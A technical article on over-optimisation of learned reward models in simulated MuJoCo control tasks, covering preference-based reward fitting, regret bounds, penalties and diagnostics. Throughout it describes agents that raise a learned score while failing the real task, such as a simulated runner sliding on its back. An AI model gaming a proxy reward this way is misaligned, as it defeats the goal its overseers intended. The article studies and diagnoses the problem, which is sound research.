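# Over-optimisation of learned reward models in simulated continuous control

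## Learned rewards and simulated control tasks

Over-optimisation of a learned reward model occurs when a reinforcement learning agent scores increasingly well on a reward that a neural network estimated from data, while its performance on the intended task falls or never becomes good. This failure occurs in language models, video games and robotics. Simulated robots are convenient for studying it because the standard benchmark tasks already have a reward function written in code. An experimenter can hide that function from the agent, train the agent on a learned substitute, and then compute how well the agent did on the original.

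### The agent, the reward and the robots

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$ (for a robot, roughly the positions and velocities of its joints) and chooses an action $a_t$ (the torques at its motors). The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, $\pi$, usually a neural network. After each action the simulator computes the next state and a numerical reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, a single run from start to finish. Training changes the policy to raise the average return $J(\pi)$.

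MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is the physics engine behind the tasks. DeepMind acquired it in 2021 and made it open source in 2022. The software library Gymnasium provides eleven tasks built on the engine. Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* page lists them in rough order of complexity, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid stand up.

HalfCheetah is a flat, two-dimensional runner with nine body parts. The policy receives 17 numbers describing positions and velocities, and sets six torques, each between −1 and 1, at the thighs, shins and feet. On Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page the reward is forward velocity minus a control cost:

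$$r(s_t,a_t)=\frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{0.05}-0.1\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the robot's horizontal position, and 0.05 seconds pass between actions. If the robot covers 0.25 metres in one step, it is moving at 5 metres per second. With all six torques at half their maximum, the control cost is 0.1 × 6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the reward for the step is 4.85. An episode always lasts 1,000 steps, so a policy that kept this up would have a return of 4,850. The control cost is at most 0.6 per step, so at a decent running speed most of the reward comes from speed. The formula does not include posture, so a robot sliding on its back gets the same reward as one galloping at the same speed and control cost. "True reward" therefore means only the benchmark's own reward function.

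Hopper (one leg) and Walker2d (two legs, often called "Walker") also have to move forward, but they can fall over. Gymnasium's *Hopper* page lists a bonus of 1 for every step in which the robot is "healthy", which mainly means that its torso is above 0.7 metres and tilted by less than 0.2 radians. The episode ends as soon as the robot leaves those limits. Gymnasium's *Walker2D* page lists the same scheme with different limits. The bonus matters when reading results because a Hopper that stands still for a whole episode gets a return of about 1,000. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target. According to Gymnasium's *Reacher* page, its reward is never positive, so the best returns are close to zero.

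| Task | State and action | True reward at each step | Episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers, 6 torques | forward velocity − 0.1‖a‖² | after 1,000 steps |
| Hopper | 11 numbers, 3 torques | 1 if healthy + forward velocity − 0.001‖a‖² | after 1,000 steps, or on a fall |
| Walker2d | 17 numbers, 6 torques | 1 if healthy + forward velocity − 0.001‖a‖² | after 1,000 steps, or on a fall |
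| Reacher | 10 numbers, 2 torques | −(distance to target) − 0.1‖a‖² | after 50 steps |

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most goals do not come with a formula. People can often tell which of two clips shows the better running, though, even when they could not write down what makes it better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built what has become the classic training procedure on that ability. It is a loop:

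1. The current policy acts in the simulator, and the program stores the resulting sequences of states and actions.
2. The program cuts pairs of short segments out of those sequences. On the robot tasks each segment lasts 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, declares a tie, or marks the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the program discards it.
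3. Supervised learning fits a reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ to all the labels collected so far.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy to raise its return under $\hat r$, the learned return. The updated policy behaves differently, which supplies new segments for step 2.

The steps run at the same time, each using the latest output of the others. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons from an untrained policy at the start, then gradually reduced the rate of labelling, reaching half the initial rate after two million frames. They kept collecting comparisons until the end of training because a reward model fitted only to early comparisons did badly in their tests.

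Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that works much like Elo ratings in chess. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the learned rewards over a segment $\sigma$. The predicted probability that segment 1 wins is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

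Training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the labels,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that segment 1 wins and $y$ is the label: 1 if segment 1 won, 0 if segment 2 won, and ½ for a tie.

Suppose two HalfCheetah segments are cut to three steps each to keep the sums short. The current model assigns rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to the steps of segment 1, a total of 2.0, and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 to those of segment 2, a total of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that segment 1 is better is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})\approx 0.69$. The true rewards are 3.1, 3.4 and 3.0 in segment 1, a total of 9.5, and 2.0, 4.5 and 3.6 in segment 2, a total of 10.1. A correct label therefore marks segment 2 as better, and the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.31\approx 1.17$. If the label had marked segment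 1 as better, the loss would have been 0.37.

Gradient descent then raises the learned reward of every step in segment 2 and lowers that of every step in segment 1. The gradient with respect to each step's reward has the same magnitude, even for the first step of segment 2, which was the worst of all six. A single label does not show which step earned the preference or how large the margin was, which here was only 0.6. The model can learn which states and actions are good only from many overlapping comparisons, and its reward for a state is largely unconstrained by the labels where few comparisons bear on that state.

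Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no prediction when the segments are equally long, so the data do not determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on it. They also assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the 0.69 above to 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.05 ≈ 0.67. This assumption keeps one careless answer about an obvious pair from dominating the loss.

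A stronger assumption is that a single number per segment can explain the choices. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) includes a variant of Walker2d in which height beats speed, speed beats stability and stability beats height. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. The ordinary MuJoCo tasks do not have this problem because their preferences come from a reward function.

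### Synthetic labels

In a simulator, a program can replace the human labeller by adding up the true reward over each of the two segments and marking the one with the higher total as the winner. Christiano and colleagues used this "synthetic oracle" alongside their human labellers, and the practice is still common. For example, the experiments in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on six MuJoCo tasks, generate 256 new synthetic preference pairs at every gradient step.

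Synthetic labels are easy to produce, but their main value for studying over-optimisation is that the same function generates the labels and grades the final policy. The agent receives only the learned reward, while the experimenter can compute the return under both the learned reward and the labelling function for any policy at any point in training. If the two returns diverge, the difference cannot be attributed to a labeller who wanted something different from what the benchmark measures.

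With human labels, that explanation remains possible. Gymnasium-style rewards, for instance, penalise large torques, which a person watching a clip cannot see, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from their tasks. Labellers also often disagree with the benchmark. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) used crowd-sourced comparisons that matched the true ranking on 73% of HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of Hopper pairs.

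Language-model researchers have to build a stand-in for the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters for this purpose. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. This "gold" reward model is itself a network fitted to human judgements, whereas the true reward in MuJoCo is a few lines of exact code.

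### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested their procedure on eight MuJoCo tasks: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Ant, Reacher, and a single and a double pendulum. Instead of ending episodes early, they applied a penalty. They compared policies trained on 700 human labels, on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and on the true reward. The reward model was small, with two layers of 64 units. The reinforcement-learning algorithm was TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

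With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, though training was less stable and results varied more. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The authors found this surprising and tentatively suggested that the learned reward was "better shaped". A shaped reward gives credit early for steps that lead to success later. The fitting procedure tends to produce one because it assigns positive reward to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they clearly did better. The instructions for that task told labellers to prefer a robot standing upright, which proved to be a useful hint.

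This was a striking result for about an hour of labelling, but it rests on five runs per curve for the synthetic labels and a single run for the human ones, and an author did the labelling for HalfCheetah and Reacher. Near-parity also does not hold in general. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), a single-author draft, trains policies on comparisons without a reward model and reports that they still score below PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a successor to TRPO) with access to the true reward on HalfCheetah. Fitting a reward model to the same comparisons did no better across the study's six environments. The methods differ too much for this to contradict the 2017 result directly, but part of the parity reported then may have come from the baseline used at the time.

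The shaping result implies that a learned reward can differ from the true reward at many states and still train a good policy, occasionally a better one than the true reward would. Whether the difference causes a failure depends on how it affects the policy that optimisation produces.

### Over-optimisation

Goodhart's law, in the wording Gao and colleagues use, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A learned reward starts out as a measure, and it may track the true reward quite well on the behaviour in the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then makes it the target and searches for whatever behaviour gets the highest score from the model, including behaviour that no comparison showed.

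Over-optimisation is optimisation that raises the learned return while the true return falls or stays far below what training on the true reward achieves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines the telltale event as a step of training that raises the average learned return and lowers the average true return.

Wahi, writing about language models, adds that this pattern misses cases where a policy exploits the proxy from the start or raises its proxy score without changing true performance. On HalfCheetah, the learned return would climb steadily while the robot never learned to run. Because the true return does not rise and then fall in these cases, the definition needs its second half, and an experiment needs a separate run on the true reward for comparison.

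Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking differently, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition. They call a reasonably correlated proxy hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than some reference policy. Suppose training on a learned reward yields a true return of 2,000, while training on the true reward yields 10,000. This is over-optimisation if the learned return kept rising, but it is not reward hacking by their definition if the reference policy's true return is only 1,500.

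*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a much broader test, which is met if the proxy far exceeds the true reward at a single state and action. This seems too broad for control tasks. Wahi's counterexample is a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which is wrong everywhere but still ranks every output correctly. Adding a constant at each step is just as harmless on HalfCheetah, because every episode has 1,000 steps. It can cause harm on Hopper with the usual early termination, because it rewards the robot for staying up longer.

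Two other failures can leave an agent with a poor true return. One is an error in a hand-written reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues divide such errors into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. On HalfCheetah, a control cost a hundred times too large would be misweighting. Rewarding fast leg movement as a stand-in for running would be an ontological error, and counting speed only over the first hundred steps would be a scope error. Optimisation can exploit all of these just as it exploits a learned reward. But someone can read a hand-written formula and correct it, and collecting more comparisons would not fix it. The errors of a learned reward depend on which behaviour the comparisons included, and they can change each time the model is refitted.

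The other is an optimiser that fails to learn. If the learned return is also low, the policy was poorly trained and has not exploited anything. The results are harder to interpret when the optimiser has a weakness that shows up only in the true return, and the remedy is to run the same optimiser on the true reward. Bakshi and Bose did this with a planner instead of a trained policy. At every time step, the planner simulates 256 candidate action sequences, each 20 steps long, scores them with a reward function, and executes the first action of an average weighted towards the high-scoring ones. A temperature setting controls how heavily the best scores count, and so how hard the planner searches.

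On HalfCheetah, switching from gentle to hard search cut the true return from 480 to 262 when the planner used a reward learned from crowd labels. With the true reward, the same change raised the return from 884 to 980, so the learned reward caused the drop. On Hopper, hard search cut the true return from 468 to 356 with the learned reward, but it also cut it from 575 to 396 with the true reward. In most of those runs the robot fell before the end of the episode, and a planner that looks only 20 steps ahead cannot predict such a fall. Without the comparison with the true reward, the Hopper result would have looked like simple over-optimisation.

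## Why an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

A reward model can predict almost every held-out comparison correctly and still train a policy that does badly on the true reward. Researchers call this reward misidentification. It can happen because held-out accuracy is an average over the behaviour in the dataset, and training can move the policy into states and actions that the dataset hardly contains.

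### From reward error to lost return

Write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+e(s,a)$$

A positive error means that the model over-scores that state and action. Let $d_\pi$ be the state-action distribution of a policy $\pi$, meaning the fraction of its time steps that it spends at each combination of state and action. Suppose every episode lasts $T$ steps, as on HalfCheetah, where $T=1{,}000$. A return is then $T$ times an average reward, so

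$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi)+T\,\mathbb E_{d_\pi}[e]$$

where $\hat J$ is the learned return and $J$ the true return. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the learned one. Writing the equation for both policies and subtracting gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+T\big(\mathbb E_{d_{\hat\pi}}[e]-\mathbb E_{d_{\pi^*}}[e]\big)$$

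The square bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than $\hat\pi$. Dropping it leaves

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le T\big(\mathbb E_{d_{\hat\pi}}[e]-\mathbb E_{d_{\pi^*}}[e]\big)$$

The left side is the regret, the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward. It is at most the episode length $T$ times the amount by which the reward model's average error under the new policy exceeds its average error under the best policy. Under-scoring good running can therefore do as much damage as over-scoring bad behaviour. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$.

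Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, but the equation for $\hat J$ holds for every policy, so it can be used to compare two checkpoints from the same run. If the learned return rises by 1,000 between them while the true return falls by 2,000, the average error at the visited states must have risen by 3 points per step.

### Policy visits and data visits

Supervised learning lowers the error on a data distribution $D$. Call the average absolute error there $\varepsilon=\mathbb E_D|e|$. To find out what it implies for a policy, multiply and divide by $D$:

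$$\mathbb E_{d_\pi}|e|=\sum_{s,a}D(s,a)\,\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{D(s,a)}\,|e(s,a)|\le K\varepsilon,\qquad K=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{D(s,a)}$$

$K$ is the largest ratio of policy visits to data visits. If $K$ bounds this ratio for both $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, the regret is at most $2TK\varepsilon$. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) prove the discounted version, $2K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, for finitely many states and actions. Their $K$ must bound the ratio at every time step.

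Suppose a HalfCheetah slides on its back in 0.1% of the data. The reward model over-scores sliding by 10 points per step and is exact everywhere else, so its average error on the data is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. If the best running earns 10 points per step and sliding earns 1, the model gives sliding 11, and the policy that is optimal for the model slides for the whole 1,000-step episode. Its learned return is 11,000 and its true return is 1,000, when running would have earned 10,000. Sliding is 1,000 times as frequent under this policy as in the data ($K$ = 1,000), so the average error rises from 0.01 to 10.

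Held-out comparisons would hardly reveal this error. If sliding fills whole segments, only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs include a sliding segment. A model that got all of those pairs wrong and the rest right would still be 99.8% accurate.

Nobody can compute $K$ for $\hat\pi$ in advance, because $\hat\pi$ depends on the fitted model. In continuous spaces $K$ may also be infinite. As Gleave and colleagues point out, an optimal policy can stay within a set of transitions that has probability zero under $D$, and the reward there could take any value without changing the average error. They rule this out by assuming that the rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that the difference in reward between two transitions is at most a constant times the distance between them. A Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, then replaces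 $K$. This helps close to the data, but the guarantee is weak elsewhere. Dividing each of HalfCheetah's 17 observations and 6 torques into ten bins gives $10^{23}$ cells, and a million time steps can reach at most a million of them.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about this mismatch for finite tasks. They measure a reward model by its expected absolute error on the data, relative to the range of the true reward, and consider the worst policy that could be optimal for a model with that error. If the data give every state and action some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model to stay within that error and still have an optimal policy with high regret.

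A reward model can have a low average error on its data and still make a bad policy optimal. Suppose the bad policy's states and actions make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, and the model matches the true reward everywhere except at those states and actions, where it predicts the true reward's maximum. The bad policy then collects the maximum at every step, so it is optimal under the model, yet the average error is below $\varepsilon$ times the range of the reward. A larger dataset with the same proportions does not remove the problem. If a task has more than $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies that share no states and actions, at least one of them must make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of any given dataset. For an error of 0.1% of the reward range, just over a thousand such policies are enough.

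Gleave and colleagues built an example in PointMaze, a MuJoCo task in which a point mass must go around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, away from the expert's route, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward with EPIC, which ignores differences that cannot affect the optimal policy and then correlates the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions. An EPIC distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent, and 1 is the maximum. For comparison, they also trained on a reward model fitted to synthetic preference comparisons.

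| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random policy's transitions | EPIC distance, expert's transitions | EPIC distance, mixture | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | −5.19 |
| Preference model | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage is closer to the true reward than the preference model is on the random policy's transitions, and even more so on the expert's, yet it trains a far worse policy. Its error shows up only on the mixture of the two, where the expert's actions carry the point around the wall and the random ones then make it stray. Mirage was designed to defeat the measurement, so it proves that this failure is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs in fitted models. The preference model, which wasn't designed to fail, trained almost as good a policy as the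 true reward did.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a regret bound for EPIC itself, and it too is proportional to $K$. *STARC* (2023) argues that this is the wrong kind of bound because a designer wants to know how much reward could be lost relative to the total available, and EPIC gives no bound on that fraction.

### When an error does no harm

A large error at a well-visited state can still leave the policy unchanged, because an error changes which of two behaviours scores higher only if it exceeds the true difference between them. If the best running in the HalfCheetah example earned 12 points per step instead of 10, and the 10-point error on sliding stayed the same, the model would still give sliding 11. The optimal policy would therefore run and lose no reward.

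To exploit an error, the policy must also be able to stay in the states where it occurs. Suppose the model over-scores only the upside-down moment of a somersault, again by 10, and the robot can be in that position for at most 2% of its steps. The false gain is at most 0.2 per step. If somersaulting reduces the reward for speed by 1 point per step, it still scores lower overall. Over-scoring a Reacher arm that spins instead of reaching for its target is more dangerous, because the arm can keep spinning. Errors in states that no policy can reach do not matter.

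The derivation covers all these cases, since the average return depends on the reward only through the visit frequencies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) builds a geometric account of over-optimisation on this fact. The same fact means that no measure of reward error can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. Gleave and colleagues give the extreme example of an environment that jumps to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies have the same return there, so even a completely wrong reward causes no regret.

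### What comparisons leave undetermined

Preference training does not measure the reward model's error directly, although we have assumed so far that it does. The training labels record only which of two segments was preferred, and several different rewards can produce the same preferences.

The simplest error in a learned reward is a constant offset, which cannot be detected by comparing segments of equal length. It is harmless in episodes of fixed length, because the two error terms in the regret bound cancel.

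Doubling the learned reward does not change which segment in a pair it ranks higher, but it does change the Bradley–Terry loss. If the learned difference is 0.8 in favour of the correct segment, doubling it cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.18. When the model already ranks every training pair correctly, increasing the scale always lowers the loss, which is one reason to normalise the learned reward. Scale does not affect which policy is optimal unless training adds a penalty or a hand-written term of fixed size.

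Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and define

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Without discounting, the added terms cancel along a segment, except for the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If $\Phi$ is 5 when the robot is upright and 0 when it is on its back, the robot gains 5 for getting up and loses 5 for falling over. Repeating the cycle earns nothing. By contrast, a bonus of 5 for every step spent upside down is not shaping, and it would add 5,000 points over an episode. With discounting and endless episodes, shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

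In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains ambiguous about the reward function even with unlimited data. They assume finitely many states and, for noisy labels, that the labeller's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

| Comparisons | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
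| Noisy labels, segments of any length | Only the reward of impossible transitions |
| Noisy labels, complete episodes | Shaping whose potential is equal at all starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless labels, segments of any length | At least the scale and impossible transitions; in some tasks, more |
| Noiseless labels, complete episodes | At least the scale, the same kind of shaping, and unreachable transitions |

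Noisy labels carry more information than noiseless ones. If segment 1 is preferred 69% of the time, the difference in reward must be 0.8, whereas a noiseless label gives only the order. Synthetic labels in MuJoCo are usually noiseless, so they lose this information. The loss can matter in environments with random transitions, because knowing the order of three outcomes worth 9, 5 and 0 does not determine whether a guaranteed 5 is better than a coin flip between 9 and 0. It is less of a concern in MuJoCo, where the physics is deterministic. The first row depends on segments of different lengths, which determine the offset, and Skalse and colleagues leave limits on segment length to future work.

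Offset, scale and shaping are therefore mostly harmless in tasks like HalfCheetah. The dangerous ambiguity comes from the finite dataset. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and options 1 and 3 once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 3 wins that one comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the learned reward of option 3 rises relative to option 1, so the best fit puts option 3 infinitely far ahead. A policy that maximises the learned reward then picks option 3, whose true reward is 0.

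Zhu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed distribution of comparisons, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as the data grows. They also prove that for any fixed number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The second theorem relies on one pair being so rare that the dataset contains it about once. Noiseless synthetic labels would prevent this particular failure, since the better option in that pair would always win. They would not help with a behaviour that appears in no comparison, because its learned reward depends on how the network generalises.

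Generalisation can also make matters better than $K$ suggests. A model that can use only forward velocity cannot over-score sliding without also over-scoring running at the same speed. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accounts for this with a coverage coefficient that considers only reward functions the model class can represent. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes it out for language-model responses. For segments it becomes

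$$C=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{\tilde r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{\sigma\sim\pi,\,\sigma'\sim\pi'}[\delta(\sigma,\sigma')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(\sigma,\sigma')\sim D}[\delta(\sigma,\sigma')^2]}}\right\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference in reward between two segments minus the difference under a candidate reward $\tilde r$ from the class $\mathcal R$. The numerator averages this error over segments from a target policy $\pi$ and a baseline policy $\pi'$, and the denominator is the error's typical size on the compared pairs. A constant offset between the true and candidate rewards cancels out in both. *LEASE* (2024) defines a similar coefficient for individual states and actions.

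The algorithm in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* can find a policy nearly as good as the target if the reward class contains the true reward and all rewards in the class are bounded. The number of comparisons it needs depends on this coefficient. Covering one good policy is enough only if the learner also avoids behaviour that the data leave uncertain. Plain maximisation of $\hat r$ does not avoid such behaviour, so the earlier bound also needs coverage of $\hat\pi$.

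Fluri and colleagues extend their negative results to preference losses. If a reward model's per-step error is small on average over the compared segments, its predicted preferences are also close to the correct ones. A reward model that passes the stricter per-step test therefore also passes the preference test, and it can still train the same bad policy.

### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

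If the trouble comes from a large $K$, an obvious response is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The usual penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two policies' action choices. For a single decision the best policy has a closed form, which Zhu and colleagues use in their analysis:

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy picks an option 0.1% of the time and the reward model wrongly scores it 10 points above all the others. The penalised policy picks that option 96% of the time with $\beta=1$, about 13% with $\beta=2$, and about 0.7% with $\beta=5$. The penalty works if it is large relative to the error, but it would hold back an option that really was 10 points better by just as much. Fluri and colleagues prove that, even with regularised optimisation, a reward model with low error can produce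 a policy with high regret when the data cover bad behaviour too thinly.

Tasks with many steps add another difficulty. A slight change in torque at one moment can tip a robot into states that the reference policy never visits, so similar actions do not guarantee similar visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise the difference between state-action distributions. They assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation $\rho>0$ over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and that the new policy goes nowhere the base policy never goes. Then

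$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma_r}\ge\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta\hat J}{\sigma_{\hat r}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb E_{d_\pi}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi}{d_{\text{base}}}\right]-1$$

$\Delta J$ and $\Delta\hat J$ are the gains over the base policy in average true and learned reward per step. $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence averages the visit ratio, whereas $K$ is its maximum.

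With a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 1, a learned gain of half a standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.07. If the base policy slid 0.1% of the time, the policy that slides for the whole episode would have a divergence of 999, and its learned gain would have to exceed 13.8 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. The theorem gives a condition that guarantees a true gain, but there may be no policy that meets it. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action choices alone can give a general guarantee of this kind.

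A KL penalty can also fail when the reward model's errors are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare, some policies get an arbitrarily high learned reward under a KL penalty without being any better than the base policy. Suppose the base policy produces errors of a million or more with probability $10^{-12}$. A policy that produces them 0.1% of the time gains at least 1,000 points of learned reward on average, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.02. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty leads to real improvement. Kwa and colleagues found that the language reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they did not test MuJoCo reward models.

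How far a policy moves from its starting behaviour is also an incomplete guide to the risk of over-optimisation. Wahi notes that a small change can concentrate the policy on a nearby exploit, while a large change can take it to regions where the learned reward is accurate.

### Worst cases and ordinary runs

These theorems concern the worst reward model consistent with some level of error, and training a reward model by gradient descent does not select for harmful errors. Policy optimisation, however, favours behaviours whose reward is overestimated, even when the errors are random, and the overestimate tends to grow as the search widens. Suppose the dataset omits 1,000 equally good behaviours, and the learned reward for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The behaviour with the highest learned reward has an expected error of about 3.2.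 Among a million behaviours, it would be about 4.9.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy reward lowers the true return when the proxy's errors are not chosen to be harmful. They generated small gridworlds, trees and random environments, drew pairs of random reward functions, and blended each pair to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward. As they raised the optimisation pressure step by step, the true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, so a wrong reward often causes no decline. That figure counts drops of any size and leaves out policies whose true return never fell but stayed well below the optimum. The proxies were random blends rather than models fitted to data, so the figure does not estimate the failure rate on MuJoCo tasks.

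Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset without new interaction, is a more extreme example. Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline training produces good policies on many benchmark datasets even when the reward is zero everywhere or is the negative of the true reward. A bound based on reward error alone would predict very poor policies. Li attributes the result to the algorithms' pessimism about behaviour outside the data, which gives the agent an incentive to stay within it, and to the limited range of behaviour in the datasets. In the terms used above, pessimism keeps $K$ small.

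Online training, the usual setting for preference learning on MuJoCo, lacks that protection and is more sensitive to the reward. Christiano and colleagues limit $K$ in another way, by collecting new comparisons from the current policy throughout training. If the policy starts to exploit a behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, that behaviour appears in the new segments, and their labels can lower its score. This may partly explain why their agents nearly matched training on the true reward, even though the theory did not rule out a large loss.

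## Using the true return to diagnose divergence

Theory cannot settle in advance whether a particular reward model will train a bad policy, but on a simulated task an experimenter can train the policy and compute its true return. If that return is low, either the reward model or the optimiser may be to blame. Three measurements help to tell these apart:

1. At regular checkpoints, run the current policy for several episodes and record the learned and the true return of the same episodes.
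2. Train a control policy on the true reward with the same optimiser, network size and number of simulator steps.
3. Run both finished policies and compute the return of each under both rewards, which gives four scores.

The true return must not influence any training decision. An experimenter who uses it to pick the best checkpoint or tune the learning rate lets information about the hidden reward shape the agent.

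### Bad reward or failed optimiser

Suppose the policy trained on the learned reward, $\pi_L$, has a much lower true return than the control, $\pi_T$. The earlier regret equation for fixed-length episodes also applies to this pair, so the lost true return equals the difference in learned return, $\hat J(\pi_T)-\hat J(\pi_L)$, plus a term for the reward model's errors. A perfect optimiser would make this difference zero or negative, but a real one can leave it positive. The arbitrary scale of the learned reward affects the size of the difference but not its sign.

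If $\pi_L$ has the higher learned return, the difference is negative and the reward model's errors account for the whole loss. The model ranks the worse policy above the better one, so switching to $\pi_T$ would have lowered the optimiser's objective. If $\pi_T$ has the higher learned return, the optimiser missed a policy that scores better on that objective.

That second result does not rule out a fault in the reward model. A third policy might have an even higher learned return but a very low true return. The same optimiser succeeded with the true reward, so the learned reward may also have caused the optimiser's failure, for instance by being nearly flat around the behaviour of an untrained robot. One quick check is to continue training $\pi_T$ on the learned reward. If its true return collapses while its learned return rises, the reward model is at fault.

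Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the four-score comparison on several simulated tasks. They trained an expert on the true reward and recorded episodes in which it took random actions with a probability between 0 and 1. They then used the true reward to label every possible pair of episodes, so 40 episodes gave 780 comparisons, 120 gave 7,140 and 324 gave 52,326. These are their results on HalfCheetah:

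| Comparisons | Validation accuracy | Learned return of $\pi_L$ | Learned return of $\pi_T$ | True return of $\pi_L$ | True return of $\pi_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 97.1% | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 | 3,447 |
| 7,140 | 99.3% | 684 | 676 | 2,968 | 3,447 |
| 52,326 | 99.7% | 191 | 816 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

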